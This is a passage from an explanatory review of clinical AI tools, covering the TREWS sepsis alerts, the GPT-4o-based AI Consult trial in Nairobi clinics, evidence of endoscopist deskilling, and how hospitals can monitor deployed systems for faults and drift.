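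Clinical staff who used TREWS did not think that understanding how it reached a result in a particular case would change their decisions. The screen starred the measurements that had most influenced each alert, but staff had little time to explore such features. They had learned what to expect from TREWS by watching how it behaved with different kinds of patients, and many had started using it because a colleague or head of department recommended it. They also wanted to know whether it had been tested on patients like their own. These findings largely agree with Durán and Jongsma, who would base belief on a system's record and on expert judgement.

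The staff could also check the alerts, which weakens the case for trusting a system on its record alone. At their request, the developers set TREWS to alert only after a patient showed a sign of organ failure, so that a doctor would have something to see at the bedside. Earlier alerts might have saved time, but doctors would have had to act on the score alone. Staff said that clinical trials might persuade them to do that, as might dismissing an alert and later learning that the patient had sepsis.

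Across five hospitals, clinicians recorded a response to 89% of 31,591 sepsis alerts from TREWS. By contrast, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic sepsis model's alerts in 2023. Clinicians who responded to TREWS did not always agree with it, since they confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the alerts they assessed.

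Researchers also studied outcomes among 6,877 patients with sepsis whom TREWS had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics, out of 590,736 people it monitored at the five hospitals. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, their risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. But the researchers did not randomize which alerts got a quick response. Patients with obvious sepsis may get both quick confirmation and quick treatment, and a ward with enough nurses may do everything sooner. The study is therefore better evidence that prompt attention helps than that TREWS caused the prompt attention.

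Few randomised trials have tested learned sepsis alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies of these alerts had measured effects on care or patients. In one of the three, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

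### A language model in Nairobi clinics

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) describes the largest early test of a language model in ordinary care, at Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes at set points during a visit, so clinicians, unlike the physicians in Goh's trial, did not have to think of a question to ask. It showed green if it found no problem, yellow for advice the clinician might want to consider, and red for a possible danger.

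The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had the AI Consult tool and others did not. Independent physicians reviewed records of the visits and found that clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. All the clinicians with the tool who answered a survey said it had improved the care they gave.

OpenAI helped to run the study, and the reviewers saw records rather than patients. AI Consult also flagged gaps in the notes, so some of the improvement may be in what clinicians wrote down. The study found no significant difference in whether patients said they felt better afterwards.

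AI Consult also ran during the comparison group's visits, but those clinicians could not see its output. Fewer visits ended with a red warning when clinicians could see the warnings than when they were hidden. This comparison is more informative than an override rate because it shows that the warnings changed what clinicians did. However, a clinician who gives in to a mistaken red warning still counts as a success, so only the physicians' reviews can show that the changes were, on balance, for the better.

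### Detection rates after endoscopists got used to AI

A doctor who relies on a good system every day may get worse at working without it. Some staff who used TREWS feared this. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected growths on the video as the doctor works. Sánchez reviews a randomised trial of 685 patients in which doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and 40.4% without it.

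Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

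A drop of six percentage points is large enough to matter to patients, and it fits the idea that doctors had come to wait for the software's marks. But other things may have changed between the two periods the study compared. The patients were different people, and the later group may have had fewer adenomas to find. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, including those with AI), so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, doctors in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, below the earlier unaided rate. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the software should have made up for much of the loss.

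The doctors may also have kept their skill but paid less attention once they were used to having help, in which case their performance might recover quickly. Three months of data cannot show how long the effect lasts. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without the software, and have both groups do some colonoscopies without it throughout the study.

### Watching for failure after installation

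Before doctors see a new system's output, a hospital can run the system silently on its own patients and compare the output with what happened. Staff can also use this period to set an alert cut-off that suits those patients. The TREWS team first checked the connection to the patient records, then turned the alert on only in the emergency department for about four months, and corrected the model and the procedure before extending the alert to the wards.

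Once a system is in use, software can monitor its inputs. Suppose a laboratory starts reporting lactate, a blood measurement used to detect sepsis, in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre. A normal value of 1 becomes 9, and the model classifies healthy patients as gravely ill. An alarm that compares this week's typical lactate value with last year's would catch the problem within days. Similar alarms can detect when a measurement stops arriving or a new scanner produces brighter images. They would miss a case like the closed factory in Véliz's example, in which the inputs look the same but their meaning has changed.

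Staff can detect a fault by tracking overrides by department and month, even when nobody knows its cause. If the system is rule-based, they can then look for the faulty rule. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide-risk alert that went off for any diagnosis of depression on a patient's list of past problems, whatever the reason for the admission.

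Data on overrides do not cover the patients the system failed to flag. Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, suggest that clinicians take the absence of an alert as reassurance. If software detects 95% of lung nodules, a radiologist may look less carefully at the films it leaves unmarked, including those with the 5% it misses. When she misses one too, the incident report records her mistake and does not mention the software. Karraz and Shahin have not tested this hypothesis, but a hospital can guard against this risk by having specialists re-read a random sample of the films the software passed as clear.

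Outcomes are the best check, but they take time to collect and can mislead. Interval cancers take up to two years to appear. A correct sepsis alert can look like a false alarm if it prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never becomes ill enough to meet the definition of sepsis. The hospital could also have clinicians answer before they see the system's advice in a random sample of cases. This would supply acceptance and resistance rates, and a steady fall in the accuracy of those first answers could be an early sign of lost skill.

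The hospital has to repeat these checks after every update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared version 1.7 of a mammography network, which the MASAI trial used, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but to no more of the interval cancers. Version 2.1 is probably an improvement, but the MASAI trial did not test it.
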